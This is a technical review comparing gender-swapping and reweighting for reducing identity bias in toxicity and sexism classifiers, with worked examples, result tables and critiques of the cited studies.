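In the small corpus, 35% of all tweets are sexist. Each weight in the table is the label's overall share (0.35 for sexist, 0.65 for non-sexist) divided by its share within each gender. The table also shows the result of two-sided swapping.

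| | Women, sexist | Women, harmless | Men, sexist | Men, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Weight of each | 0.583 | 1.625 | 3.5 | 0.722 |
| Weighted total | 35 | 65 | 35 | 65 |
| Converted copies added by swapping | 10 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Total after swapping | 70 | 130 | 70 | 130 |

Both methods bring the sexist share to 35% for each gender. Reweighting counts each of the 10 sexist tweets about men 3.5 times. Swapping adds 60 tweets that people wrote about women, with the gender words changed. The swapped tweets give the classifier more varied examples, provided that they still make sense and their labels are still correct. With reweighting, the classifier learns about sexism against men only from the 10 real tweets, and any oddity in them also counts 3.5 times.

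Because all tweets in a group-label cell get the same weight, reweighting does not change what the tweets within a cell are like:

$$P_w(x^-\mid y,z)=P(x^-\mid y,z)$$

Here $P_w$ is the weighted distribution. Suppose again that 30 tweets about women and 2 about men contain "kitchen", and that 24 of the 30 and 1 of the 2 are sexist. After swapping, each gender has 32 such tweets, 25 of them sexist, so gender doesn't help predict their labels. After reweighting, the "kitchen" tweets about women have a total weight of 23.8, and those about men have a total weight of 4.2. Sexist tweets make up 59% of the weight for women and 83% for men. Gender no longer predicts the label on its own, but it still does in combination with "kitchen", and the prediction for men depends on just two tweets.

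People write different things about women and men. Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in reweighting because it lets the ideal distribution keep those differences. Swapping does not, because it also assumes that the rest of the text is independent of gender and that, given the rest of the text, gender has no bearing on the label.

Reweighting also corrects for names and other words missing from the list of pairs, one of two problems that swapping leaves unsolved. Suppose "Mary" occurs in 6 sexist and 4 harmless tweets about women, always together with "she". If the program swaps only the pronoun, 60% of the tweets containing "Mary" are still sexist. Reweighting changes these counts to 3.5 and 6.5, so the share falls to 35%, as it does for "she". This works only if the tweet also contains a word from the list, because otherwise the program would not count it as a tweet about a woman.

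Reweighting can also remove the gap between tweets with and without gender words. When the corpus included 200 tweets without gender words, 35% of the tweets with gender words were still sexist after swapping, compared with 10% of those without. Reweighting can treat "no gender word" as a third value of $Z$. The overall rate of sexist tweets is now 90 in 400, or 22.5%, and the weights bring all three groups to that rate, so the presence of a gender word no longer suggests sexism.

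### Tests with fifty identity groups

Swapping is hard to extend to dozens of groups. To balance fifty identity terms completely, a program would have to make 49 altered copies of each text that mentions one. Many of the copies would be nonsensical, since "blind" can rarely be replaced with "Mexican" in a sentence. On their two larger datasets, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared reweighting with data supplementation, which Dixon and colleagues had used on the Wikipedia comments, rather than with swapping.

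Dixon's team took terms that were too common in toxic comments and added harmless texts containing them, until the proportion of texts with each term that were toxic matched the proportion in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths. Going by the published counts, "gay" alone requires roughly 3,500 new texts. If we ignore length and other terms, reweighting instead counts each harmless comment containing "gay" about 2.1 times and each toxic one 0.17 times.

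Zhang and colleagues describe supplementation as costly because it requires extra labelled data. Dixon's team kept the cost fairly low by taking 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assuming they were harmless, which they confirmed for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. However, few projects have such a convenient source, and encyclopedia articles can't supply the missing examples when a term appears too rarely in abusive texts.

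| Dataset | Training | Original AUC | Template AUC | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity Comments (Wikipedia) | unchanged | .960 | .952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| | supplemented | .959 | .960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| | reweighted | .956 | .961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Jigsaw Toxicity (news sites) | unchanged | .928 | .993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| | supplemented | .928 | .999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| | reweighted | .922 | .999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

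On the Wikipedia comments, reweighting cut FPED by 35% and supplementation cut it by 29%. The original AUC fell by less than half a point with either method. Having more data does not explain the benefit of supplementation, because adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages raised FPED slightly, to about 7.8. Reweighting also cut FNED by 32%, compared with 16% for supplementation. This may be because reweighting also changes how much abusive texts count, while supplementation added only harmless texts.

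Reweighting's lead over supplementation on this dataset is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues took the other two sets of results from Dixon's paper and did not test the differences for statistical significance. Reweighting also left a good deal of bias. On average, a term's false positive rate still differed from the overall rate by almost 10 percentage points, down from 15.

The Jigsaw dataset is eleven times as large. Its comments are labelled with the identities they mention, and Zhang and colleagues used these labels instead of a word list. For the supplemented version, they added 15,249 comments from the Wikipedia data. Reweighting reduced FPED by 97% and supplementation reduced it by 94%. Both reductions and the gains in template AUC were statistically significant, but the difference in FPED between the two methods was not. Neither method reduced FNED significantly. Reweighting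 also lowered the original AUC by 0.6 points, a small but significant loss that supplementation avoided.

Reweighting lowered FPED by nearly eliminating false positives, not by treating every group equally badly. The overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, and the false negative rate fell from 6.8% to 6.1%. Every term appears in the same number of harmless sentences, so the distances above the overall false positive rate add up to the same total as the distances below it. No rate can be below zero, so with fifty terms and an overall rate of 0.035, FPED can be at most 2 × 50 × 0.035 = 3.5. The unweighted classifier's 3.088 is close to this limit, which means that a few terms accounted for most of its false positives. At an overall rate of 0.001, the limit is only about 0.1.

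The weights also had the intended effect on the training data, at least for the identities that the dataset labels. Weighting reduced the share of toxic comments containing "gay" from 1.29% to 0.39%, close to the word's share of all comments, which was 0.35% before weighting and 0.34% after. The share of toxic comments containing "white" fell from 5.98% to 2.89%, still above the word's share of all comments, which was 2.13% before and 2.14% after. "American" and "old" stayed as overrepresented in toxic comments as before, probably because the identity labels have no categories for nationality or age.

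### A newer model on real comments

These tests measured bias with template sentences. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested reweighting on real comments from the same news sites, using 160,000 comments to train DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text. Unlike Zhang's weights, Surana's give every combination of group and label the same total weight, with a limit of 50 for any one comment. Label and identity still become roughly independent, but toxic comments, only 8% of the data, now count about as much as harmless ones, and small groups as much as large ones.

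Surana measured how often a toxic comment that mentions no identity scores higher than a harmless comment that mentions a given group. Reweighting raised this rate for all eight groups tested, including from 80.1% to 91.7% for gay and lesbian people. The reverse comparison got worse. Toxic comments about women outranked harmless comments without an identity 95.4% of the time before reweighting and 85.2% after. The ranking of comments within each group hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the weights mainly shift all of a group's scores by a similar amount, as in the logistic regression of Ionescu and colleagues.

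Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926, more than twice the loss on Zhang's Jigsaw data, though the more drastic weights may be partly responsible. The scores also became less reliable as probabilities. Before reweighting, the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.7 percentage points larger for comments that mention white people than for comments that mention no identity. After reweighting, it was 23.2 points larger. Some mismatch is expected, because the weights train the model for a distribution in which every group has the same rate of toxicity, while the rates differ among the real comments in the test set.

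## The two methods compared on sexist tweets

Swapping is practical when there are only two genders to exchange, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with reweighting on the sexist tweets. Swapping narrowed the gaps between women and men more than reweighting did, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary tweets less. Reweighting was better at telling abusive template sentences from harmless ones. How much either advantage matters depends on what the two test sets measure.

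### One network, three versions of the data

The dataset has 12,097 tweets, 24.7% of them sexist. Most come from a collection that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016 as a list of tweet IDs without the text. Researchers have to download the text from Twitter, so they can't get tweets that have since been deleted. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 of about 16,000 tweets in late 2018. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) reports recovering only 11,170 of 16,907.

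Zhang's team therefore worked with fewer tweets than Park and colleagues, who reported 18,000, a third of them sexist. That share is probably higher than in Zhang's data because it also counts racist tweets. Park's thesis, *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), lists 12,427 harmless tweets, 3,864 sexist ones and 2,059 racist ones. These add up to 18,350 tweets, 32% of them sexist or racist, which is close to the published figures. Without the racist tweets, 16,291 would remain, 24% of them sexist, nearly the same share as in Zhang's data. If so, Park's team either removed the racist tweets after counting them or trained its classifiers on them too.

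Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a close relative of the GRU, and started it from GloVe, a standard set of pre-trained word vectors. They randomly split the tweets into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and averaged every result over ten runs with different random starting values.

For the swapped version, they added 2,723 copies of tweets with the gender words exchanged. They say only that the copies balance the identity terms across labels, which could mean they copied every tweet with a listed word or just enough tweets to even out the proportions. Only the first approach gives every such tweet a swapped counterpart. If they copied every such tweet in the training and validation sets, a quarter of the tweets in those sets contain a gender word.

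The weighted version uses the gender words themselves as $Z$, so a tweet with "girl" can have a different weight from a tweet with "woman". Tweets without any gender word form a group of their own.

Zhang and colleagues' template sentences follow Park's frames, but there are 76,497 of them instead of 1,152. Zhang's team doesn't give its threshold for flagging a sentence. Park's team chose the threshold that made the two error rates equal. Zhang's team apparently did not do this on the news-site data, where the weighted classifier's two error rates on the templates were far apart.

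The threshold matters because a classifier that flags very little can't have a large FPED. With a template AUC of about 0.65 and bell-shaped scores, a threshold that made the false positive and false negative rates equal would put both at roughly 39%. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives, which limits how far the false positive rates can differ between groups. The uncorrected LSTM had an FPED of .147, against .254 to .306 for Park's networks with Google News vectors, but this is not good evidence that the LSTM was less biased.

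### Smaller gaps or better ranking

| Word vectors | Training | Original AUC | Template AUC | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | unchanged | .920 | .673 | .147 | .204 |
| | swapped | .911 | .651 | .047 | .050 |
| | reweighted | .897 | .686 | .057 | .086 |
| Debiased | unchanged | .900 | .624 | .049 | .099 |
| | swapped | .890 | .611 | .008 | .013 |
| | reweighted | .881 | .647 | .007 | .024 |

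With the GloVe vectors, swapping reduced FPED by 68% and reweighting by 61%. For FNED, the reductions were 75% and 58%. Swapping lowered the original AUC by 0.9 points and reweighting by 2.3. All these changes from the uncorrected classifier are statistically significant. The two methods also differ significantly in original AUC, template AUC and FNED, but not in FPED. Swapping was therefore significantly fairer only in false negatives, meaning that it missed abuse of women and abuse of men at more nearly equal rates.

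On template AUC, reweighting led by 3.5 points, though neither method differed significantly from the uncorrected classifier.

Zhang and colleagues don't name their significance test. If it compares the ten runs, it shows that the differences would probably persist after retraining on the same tweets, but not that they would hold for new ones. The test set has only about 1,210 tweets, roughly 300 of them sexist. By the usual formula, an AUC near .91 measured on so few tweets has a standard error of about .012, and the two methods differ by .014. The uncertainty in the difference is smaller, since both classifiers scored the same tweets, but it isn't negligible.

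Debiased vectors did surprisingly well by themselves, cutting FPED by 67%, about as much as swapping, and FNED by 51%. But they lowered the original AUC by 2 points and the template AUC by almost 5. In Park's experiments, they had increased FPED in all three networks. The choice of word vectors may explain some of the disagreement. Park's team replaced ordinary Google News vectors with debiased ones. If Zhang's team replaced GloVe with the same published debiased set, they changed the source of the vectors as well as the gender information in them.

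Combining either method with debiased vectors gave an FPED below .01. Swapping no longer had the lower FPED, but it still had the lower FNED and the higher original AUC.

### Whether the lost accuracy is a real loss

Some fall in the original AUC is unavoidable, because treating "woman" as a sign of sexism helps a classifier on the skewed held-out tweets. The small corpus from the earlier sections, with 60 sexist tweets among 100 about women and 10 among 100 about men, gives an idea of the possible size of this effect. Suppose that the rest of the text, without the gender words, is enough to rank tweets with an AUC of .85, equally well for both genders. A second classifier uses the same evidence but also multiplies the odds of sexism by 13.5 whenever a tweet mentions women. With bell-shaped scores, the AUCs come out as follows:

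| Classifier | Test tweets as skewed as the training tweets | Test tweets with 35% sexist for each gender |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | .85 | .85 |
| Uses gender | .91 | .78 |

The biased classifier scores 6 points higher than the debiased one on the skewed test and 7 points lower on the balanced test. Someone who ran only the skewed test would conclude that removing the bias had made the classifier much worse.

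Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower original AUCs to weakening the bias. Park and colleagues, who saw similar losses, suspected that the methods sometimes keep a classifier from using features that really distinguish abuse from harmless text. Either effect would lower the original AUC, and neither team ran a test to separate them.

Bias removal, as FPED and FNED measure it, can't fully explain the loss of original AUC. If it did, the method that removed more bias should have lost more AUC, but reweighting lost two and a half times as much as swapping and left larger gaps.

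Part of reweighting's extra loss of accuracy may be harmless. Reweighting also weakens the link between sexism and the mere presence of a gender word, while swapping leaves that link in place. The link helps a classifier on held-out tweets too, so weakening it lowers accuracy there. But uneven weights also make a classifier depend heavily on a few examples, and any accuracy lost for that reason is a real loss.

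The tweets contain shortcuts besides gender. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found that the four words most strongly associated with abuse in the Waseem and Hovy collection were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". These words rank highest because many of the sexist tweets are about women as football commentators. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), most of the tweets labelled sexist concern debates over one Australian television show.

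Wiegand and his co-authors trained a classifier on the collection and gave it 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. They also removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse from the dataset and trained again. The classifier's F1, a score that combines the share of abusive texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 80.5 to 74.7.

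A few people also wrote most of the sexist tweets. Wiegand and colleagues traced more than 70% of them to two accounts. Arango and colleagues retested two classifiers that had published F1 scores above 93%. On tweets by users absent from the training data, F1 fell below 44%, though errors in the original experiments account for some of that drop. Zhang's random split presumably put the same authors in both the training and the test tweets, so the original AUC partly measures how well a network recognizes their style and topics.

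These shortcuts may also explain why reweighting lost more, though this is a conjecture that neither Zhang's team nor Park's considered. Sexist tweets that mention women are too common in the data, so they get weights below 1, and many of them are the tweets about female commentators. Reweighting makes those tweets count less, while swapping adds copies that keep the words "football" and "announcer". A network trained with weights might therefore rely less on sport as a sign of sexism. Its score on the held-out tweets would then fall, and it might do better on sentences about other topics, which would match the results.

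A better test would use real texts in which gender doesn't predict the label. Tokpo (2024) built test sets like this for *FairFlow*, a study of automated swapping. In the toxicity data, women make up 77% of the toxic training examples, but the test set has equal numbers of women and men and is half toxic. Relying on gender gives a classifier no overall advantage there, so if a corrected classifier still did worse than an uncorrected one, it would have lost something useful.

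An easier check would be to weight the held-out tweets with Zhang and colleagues' weights. Under the assumptions of their proof, this would estimate each classifier's performance on the ideal distribution. They weighted the validation tweets but apparently report the original AUC on unweighted test tweets. The estimate would be rough, because few of the 300 sexist test tweets are likely to mention men. Weighting also wouldn't remove the advantage from familiar authors.

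### Why swapping scored lower on the templates

Swapping lowered the template AUC from .673 to .651. Zhang and colleagues treat this drop differently from the drop in the original AUC. They take it as a sign that swapping narrows the gaps but makes the classifier less accurate. They blame the method's assumptions, which they illustrate with the sentence "He gives birth."

The evidence for this is weak. The drop of 2.2 points is not statistically significant, as they acknowledge, and Park and colleagues found the opposite. Park's team tested swapping by itself, with debiased vectors, and with prior training on a larger dataset, in three networks each time. Template AUC rose in all nine comparisons where only swapping changed, by between 0.7 and 5.8 points. If false assumptions regularly damaged a classifier's accuracy on templates, at least some of these comparisons should have shown a drop.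 However, Park's team reported no significance tests for these results and trained its networks on more tweets.

The template sentences also pose a problem that neither team raises. Real tweets may violate swapping's assumptions about how gender relates to the label and to the rest of the text, but the templates satisfy them almost exactly, because every frame appears with both male and female words and the label depends only on the frame. For example, "You are a filthy woman" and "You are a filthy man" both count as abusive. A classifier that has learned to ignore gender words is therefore well suited to this test, even if ignoring them is a mistake on real tweets.

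The assumptions could still do harm indirectly. A sexist tweet about women may become nonsense when the program swaps the gendered words, but the copy keeps the original label. Enough such copies would add noise to the training data, which can lower accuracy on any test, including the templates. So the explanation may be correct, but a drop that could be due to chance hardly supports it, and Park's results count against it.

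Swapping's smaller gaps are also less impressive because the templates resemble swapped tweets. Swapping trains a network to give the same output when only the gender words change, and FPED and FNED on the templates measure almost only that. Reweighting does not train for this consistency, so it has no comparable advantage on this test.

Template AUC barely measures gender bias in this experiment. If the scores are bell-shaped and the threshold gave roughly equal false positive and false negative rates, removing the uncorrected classifier's entire gender gap would have raised its template AUC by only about half a point. The low AUCs are probably due more to the mismatch that also affected Park's networks, which were trained on sexist tweets but tested on general insults such as "idiotic" and "pathetic".

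Wiegand and colleagues found a similar weakness outside the templates. Their classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets had an F1 of only 60.9 on the larger collection of general abuse that Park's team also used. Reweighting's 3.5-point lead on the templates thus comes mainly from recognizing general insults better. This is useful, but with template AUCs of .651 and .686, both classifiers would often score a harmless sentence as more abusive than an insult.

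### Later comparisons

No one appears to have repeated the comparison on the sexist tweets, and an exact replication may no longer be possible because so many of the tweets have been deleted. Its results are also hard to compare with those of other studies. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, found little agreement on how to measure bias or the effect of reducing it.

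In the closest later work, Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on news-site comments and online biographies, using larger networks already trained on general text. They measured two kinds of gender gap, one between real texts and one between altered versions of the same text. On the comments, each method reduced the kind of gap it was designed for but tended to widen the other.

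## Whether a text keeps its meaning and label when gender is swapped

A gender-swapped tweet is good training material only if it still makes sense and the original tweet's label is still correct for it. The program that makes the swapped copies doesn't check either requirement. Zhang and colleagues express these requirements in two equations and argue that real texts sometimes violate both.

### What swapping takes for granted

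Let $X^-$ again be a text without its gender words, $Y$ its label, $Z$ the gender it mentions and $Q$ the ideal distribution. Swapping assumes that

$$Q(X^-\mid Z)=Q(X^-)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(Y\mid X^-,Z)=Q(Y\mid X^-)$$

The equation on the left is the content assumption, which holds if people write the same things about men as about women, and equally often. The equation on the right is the label assumption, which holds if swapping the gender words never changes whether a text is abusive.

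Together they imply that label and gender are independent:

$$\begin{aligned}Q(Y\mid Z)&=\sum_{x^-}Q(Y\mid x^-,Z)\,Q(x^-\mid Z)\\&=\sum_{x^-}Q(Y\mid x^-)\,Q(x^-)=Q(Y)\end{aligned}$$

Reweighting requires only that this last result be true of the ideal distribution, since its other assumptions concern how texts were selected. Swapping requires more, because the result can hold even when either of swapping's assumptions fails. Suppose that 35% of the tweets about each gender are sexist, but only tweets about women mention pregnancy. Label and gender are then independent, but the content assumption is false. Or suppose that "should smile more" is sexist only when aimed at women, "should never cry" is sexist only when aimed at men, and both remarks are equally common for each gender. The share of sexist tweets can still be the same for both genders, but the label assumption is false. If only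 women were the target of such remarks, and nothing offset them, the shares would differ and reweighting's requirement would fail too.

### Texts that no longer make sense

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a failure of the content assumption with "He gives birth." Some transgender men give birth, so the sentence isn't strictly meaningless, but it would be far rarer than "She gives birth" even in a world without prejudice. Other swapped copies make sense but are false. *FairFlow* includes a biography of a woman who won the Miss Earth contest, and a plain swap turns her into a man. To avoid such false copies, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, leave out sentences that contain years or political and historical keywords.

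Swapping one word sometimes requires swapping another. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church", whose counterpart is "Jews go to temple". A program that replaces only the name of the group produces "Jews go to church".

Many bad copies are the program's mistakes and have nothing to do with either assumption. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) gives examples from a widely used word list with paired first names. The list lacked "himself" and "herself", so a sentence about Ryan became "Shirley enjoys challenging himself". It also lacked "Mark", so that name stayed the same when "he" became "she". When a woman was changed to a man, her "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

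A part-of-speech tagger can tell the two uses of "her" apart, but it can't help with "bachelor", which is a noun whether it means a degree or an unmarried man. A longer list of words to swap fills in missing words but also adds more words with double meanings.

In languages with grammatical gender, even a perfect list of word pairs is not enough. In Spanish, "the new teacher is tired" is "la nueva profesora está cansada" for a woman and "el nuevo profesor está cansado" for a man. Four of the five words change, while the English sentence has no gendered words. The program must also leave "la mesa" (the table) unchanged, because its gender has nothing to do with people. In 2019, Ran Zmigrod and colleagues developed a method for such languages that uses the grammatical links between words to change articles and adjectives along with the noun. According to Tokpo and Calders, the method still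 can't handle names, and it produces ungrammatical sentences in English.

Swapping also doesn't easily extend to people who are neither men nor women. If a comment about a nonbinary person contains no word on the list, the program makes no copy, and any link between "nonbinary" and abuse remains. A third version of every text, with "they" for "he" or "she", would need different verb forms and would often be ambiguous, since "they" can also refer to several people. Görge and colleagues, Tokpo and Calders, and Parihar and colleagues all tested their improved methods on only two genders and list this as a limitation or a simplification.

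### Sexism that works in only one direction

The assumption that a swapped text keeps its label is plausible for general insults but much less so for sexism, where the label depends on gender. "Women have no business commentating on football" repeats an old prejudice. Swapping in "men" produces a strange remark that few people would call sexist, but the copy is still labeled sexist. The opposite error also occurs. "He should smile more" is usually harmless, but many women know "She should smile more" as a sexist remark, and the swapped copy enters the training data labeled as harmless.

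How much damage this does depends on which versions of a text the original dataset contains. Suppose it has 30 tweets telling women to smile more, all labelled sexist, and 30 telling men to do so, all labelled harmless. A classifier can get all 60 right by using gender. After two-sided swapping, there are 60 tweets of each version, 30 labelled sexist and 30 labelled harmless. The best possible score for either version is then 0.5, and the classifier can no longer recognize this kind of sexism. Reweighting doesn't change the texts or labels, so the classifier can still tell the two versions apart. If the dataset contains only the tweets about women, swapping does less harm, because the classifier still flags them, though it also flags the same remark about men.

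Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In their example, "That's so gay" is arguably toxic because people use "gay" as an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. They warn that a classifier forced to treat both sentences alike may harm the more vulnerable group.

Garg and colleagues also propose a filter that makes pairs only from comments labelled harmless, on the idea that asymmetric pairs are rarer among them. If a comment is toxic only because it applies a stereotype to a particular group, naming almost any other group makes it harmless, so most of its altered versions need a new label. A harmless comment can usually keep its label, because only a few substitutions would produce a stereotype. They acknowledge that the filter is not perfect, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" would turn into one that mentions "white power".

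The equivalent for gender-swapping would be to copy only the harmless tweets. In the small corpus from the earlier sections, this gives 130 harmless tweets for each gender but leaves 60 sexist tweets about women and 10 about men. The odds of sexism are then six times as high for tweets about women as for tweets about men, down from 13.5 times. The filter avoids most of the doubtful labels but leaves much of the bias that swapping is supposed to remove.

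Garg and colleagues tried the filter with a different training method, which adds no copies but penalizes the classifier for scoring a comment and its altered version differently. The filter didn't protect the asymmetric pairs. On toxic comments, the average difference in score between versions fell from .241 to .010 when the penalty covered all comments, and to .029 when it covered only the harmless ones. The network had learned nearly identical internal representations for the different identity terms, so it could no longer distinguish them in toxic comments either. Adding altered copies to the training data without a filter reduced the difference only to .155. Filtered copying might preserve more of the distinction, because the remaining imbalance favors representing the words differently, but Garg and colleagues did not test it.

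Among test comments with identity terms, the network trained with the strictest version of the penalty missed 83 toxic ones that an ordinary network had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these, about a third, to be asymmetric. The network also correctly classified 20 comments that the ordinary one had got wrong, and none of those were asymmetric.

### Edits that change the label on purpose

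Gender-swapping is also called counterfactual data augmentation, which is easy to confuse with "counterfactually augmented data". The second term usually means nearly the opposite. People make the smallest edit that changes a text's correct label, such as turning a sexist tweet into one that isn't sexist, and add the edited text to the training data with its new label. This is meant to show the classifier which words determine the label.

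*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) uses tweets that crowd workers had edited until they were no longer sexist, in some cases by changing the gender words. These gender-word edits are evidence against the assumption that a text keeps its label when gender is swapped. If "Women can't drive" becomes "Men can't drive", an editor may label the result as not sexist, while a swapping program keeps the label "sexist". But not every such edit is a swap, since an editor can also replace "women" with "people".

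Sen and colleagues trained classifiers with and without edited texts. They tested the classifiers on posts from other sources that contain gender words or other identity terms, and on HateCheck, the test suite of artificial sentences. The table gives their results for BERT. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the harmful and the harmless texts.

| Task and test texts | Training | False positive rate | False negative rate | Macro F1 |
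|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | originals | .16 | .64 | .57 |
| | with edits | .37 | .33 | .65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | originals | .32 | .57 | .49 |
| | with edits | .49 | .41 | .53 |
| Hate speech, real posts | originals | .36 | .44 | .60 |
| | with edits | .43 | .24 | .65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | originals | .24 | .35 | .67 |
| | with edits | .08 | .13 | .88 |

The edits improved the classifiers overall, but they also led to more false positives in three of the four tests. On real posts with gender words, the false positive rate for sexism more than doubled. Part of the increase comes from the classifier flagging more posts in general, since it also missed far fewer sexist posts. The training data may have contributed to this, because half of the tweets were sexist in the version with edits, compared with 44% in the original.

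BERT's false positive rate on HateCheck also depended on the kind of edit. It was highest when the edited texts came from changes to gender words or identity terms, rather than from general changes such as adding "not". This is as one would expect, because if a sexist tweet and its harmless version differ only in the word "women", the classifier learns that "women" makes the difference. The one test in which false positives fell fits this explanation. Most of the edits for hate speech changed emotional words instead, and the classifier became better at recognizing sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless.

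These results therefore don't count against swapping, which gives both versions the same label and so weakens the link between "women" and sexism. They do show that the opposite policy, giving each edited text its true label, has a drawback. It preserves the difference that gender sometimes makes, but it can teach a classifier to treat gender as relevant where it isn't.

### Whether odd sentences do any harm

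A defender of swapping can reply that it doesn't matter if "He gives birth" sounds odd, because the copy is only meant to teach the classifier that "he" and "she" have no bearing on the label. If the label assumption holds, the correct label for a text depends only on its other words. Odd copies then change how often certain sentences appear in training, but not their correct labels.

This answers the complaint about nonsense, but a false content assumption causes another problem. Swapping leaves the relation between the label and the rest of the text exactly as it was in the collected data:

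$$P_{\text{swap}}(Y\mid X^-)=P(Y\mid X^-)$$

The small corpus had too many sexist tweets about women and too few about men. These errors cancel out for a word that people use equally often about both, but the excess remains for a word they use only about women. The table shows the effect on two invented words in the imaginary collection described earlier, in which 35% of the tweets were sexist before the collectors made their selection.

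| Sexist tweets among those with the word | Before selection | Collected | After swapping | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee", used equally about both | 14 of 40 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| "pregnant", used only about women | 7 of 20 (35%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3.5 of 10 (35%) |

A classifier trained on the swapped tweets could still treat "pregnant" as a sign of sexism. Because it would do so for men and women alike, a test that swaps only the gender words would not detect this bias, even though in practice nearly all the false positives would be tweets about women.

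### What better copies achieve

If unnatural copies harm classifiers, more natural ones should improve them. Tokpo and Calders tested this by training a language model to write the swaps. A program first swapped words using the word list. One model then marked words that looked out of place, another replaced them, and a third discarded copies that still seemed to be about the original gender. They trained the final model on the corrected pairs, and it could also handle words and names missing from the list.

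On comments from news sites, the model-written swaps read more smoothly. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 92.8, compared with 109.5 for plain swaps with paired names and 100.8 for the originals. But the plain swaps produced the fairer classifier. The share of toxic comments it caught differed between women and men by .021 and its false positive rate by .126, compared with .039 and .161 for the model-written swaps. On biographies, the model-written swaps did slightly better. The figures for the comments need some caution because the uncorrected classifier had gaps of about .94 on both measures, close to the maximum of 1.

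The later *FairFlow* study used a similarly skewed sample of the same comments and found much smaller gaps in the uncorrected classifier. Tokpo tested two versions of the repair, one starting from the existing word list and one from a list a program compiled from just the pair "she" and "he". The test comments were the balanced set described earlier.

| Training comments | Perplexity | Gap in toxic comments caught | Gap in false positives | Accuracy |
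|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 69.7 | .120 | .160 | 88.5% |
| with plain swaps | 76.4 | .010 | .070 | 90.3% |
| with repaired swaps, existing list | 65.8 | .005 | .065 | 90.8% |
| with repaired swaps, automatic list | 64.0 | .040 | .080 | 90.0% |

Plain swaps, even with their errors, removed most of the gender gap in how many toxic comments the classifier caught and raised its accuracy by almost two points. On a balanced test set, this is good evidence that the classifier lost little of value by learning to ignore gender. Repairing the swaps added almost nothing. In a test set of about 1,000 comments, the difference between gaps of .010 and .005 is roughly one comment. The most fluent copies, made with the automatic list, left larger gaps than the plain swaps.

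The defenders' reply therefore holds up well for toxicity, a label that seldom depends on gender. Neither study tested sexism.

Odd sentences may do more damage when engineers use them to continue a language model's general training. Parihar and colleagues measured how often BERT ranked a meaningful completion of a sentence above a meaningless one. The figure was 79.9% at first, 68.4% after further training on plain swaps, and 78.7% after training on swaps that a larger model had rephrased with more context. The corresponding figures for GPT-2 were 77.5%, 69.6% and 75.3%. However, on two of three tests of gender gaps in later tasks, BERT did about equally well with either kind of swap.

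Parihar and colleagues did not train a model on the same texts without swapping, so some of the drop could come from the additional training. Görge and colleagues made this comparison in their own experiments, with models of up to eight billion parameters. In several cases, training on unswapped text produced much or all of the apparent benefit of reducing bias in the data.

Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, used GPT-4 to write the gender-swapped copies. Their classifier was more accurate than one trained with plain swaps (99.1% vs. 95.6%), but its accuracy differed more between women and men (1.9 points vs. 0.7). The classifier only had to decide whether a short sentence mentioned "cash", so these results are weak evidence about detecting abuse.

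### How often a swap is right

Görge and colleagues asked a person to judge the swaps directly. Their plain method finds gender words with a list and a part-of-speech tagger and replaces them in about half of the suitable sentences. The improved method first excludes political and historical sentences and estimates how many swaps would balance the dataset. A language model then chooses most of the replacement words, and a final check rejects copies with grammatical or factual errors. They applied both methods to words about gender, age and religion in news, Wikipedia articles and other web pages.

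| Words exchanged | Sentences changed, plain | Sentences changed, improved | Rated correct, plain | Rated correct, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38% | 16% | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 34% | 2% | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 30% | 6% | 6% | 46% |

These ratings come from a single person who looked at 100 sentences. They also don't measure only the quality of the swapped copies, because leaving a sentence unchanged counted as correct if the sentence was unsuitable for swapping. For age, the improved method changed only 2% of the sentences, so most of its 78% rating probably comes from sentences it correctly left unchanged. For gender, if the 100 sentences were typical of the dataset, only about 16 had been changed, and the rating could be 77% even if most of those 16 were wrong.

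Despite this restraint, the improved method balanced gender words better than plain swapping did. Male words made up 72% of all gender words in the original texts, 62% after plain swapping and 58% after the improved method. For age and religion, the improved method changed so little that the imbalance fell by less than a tenth.

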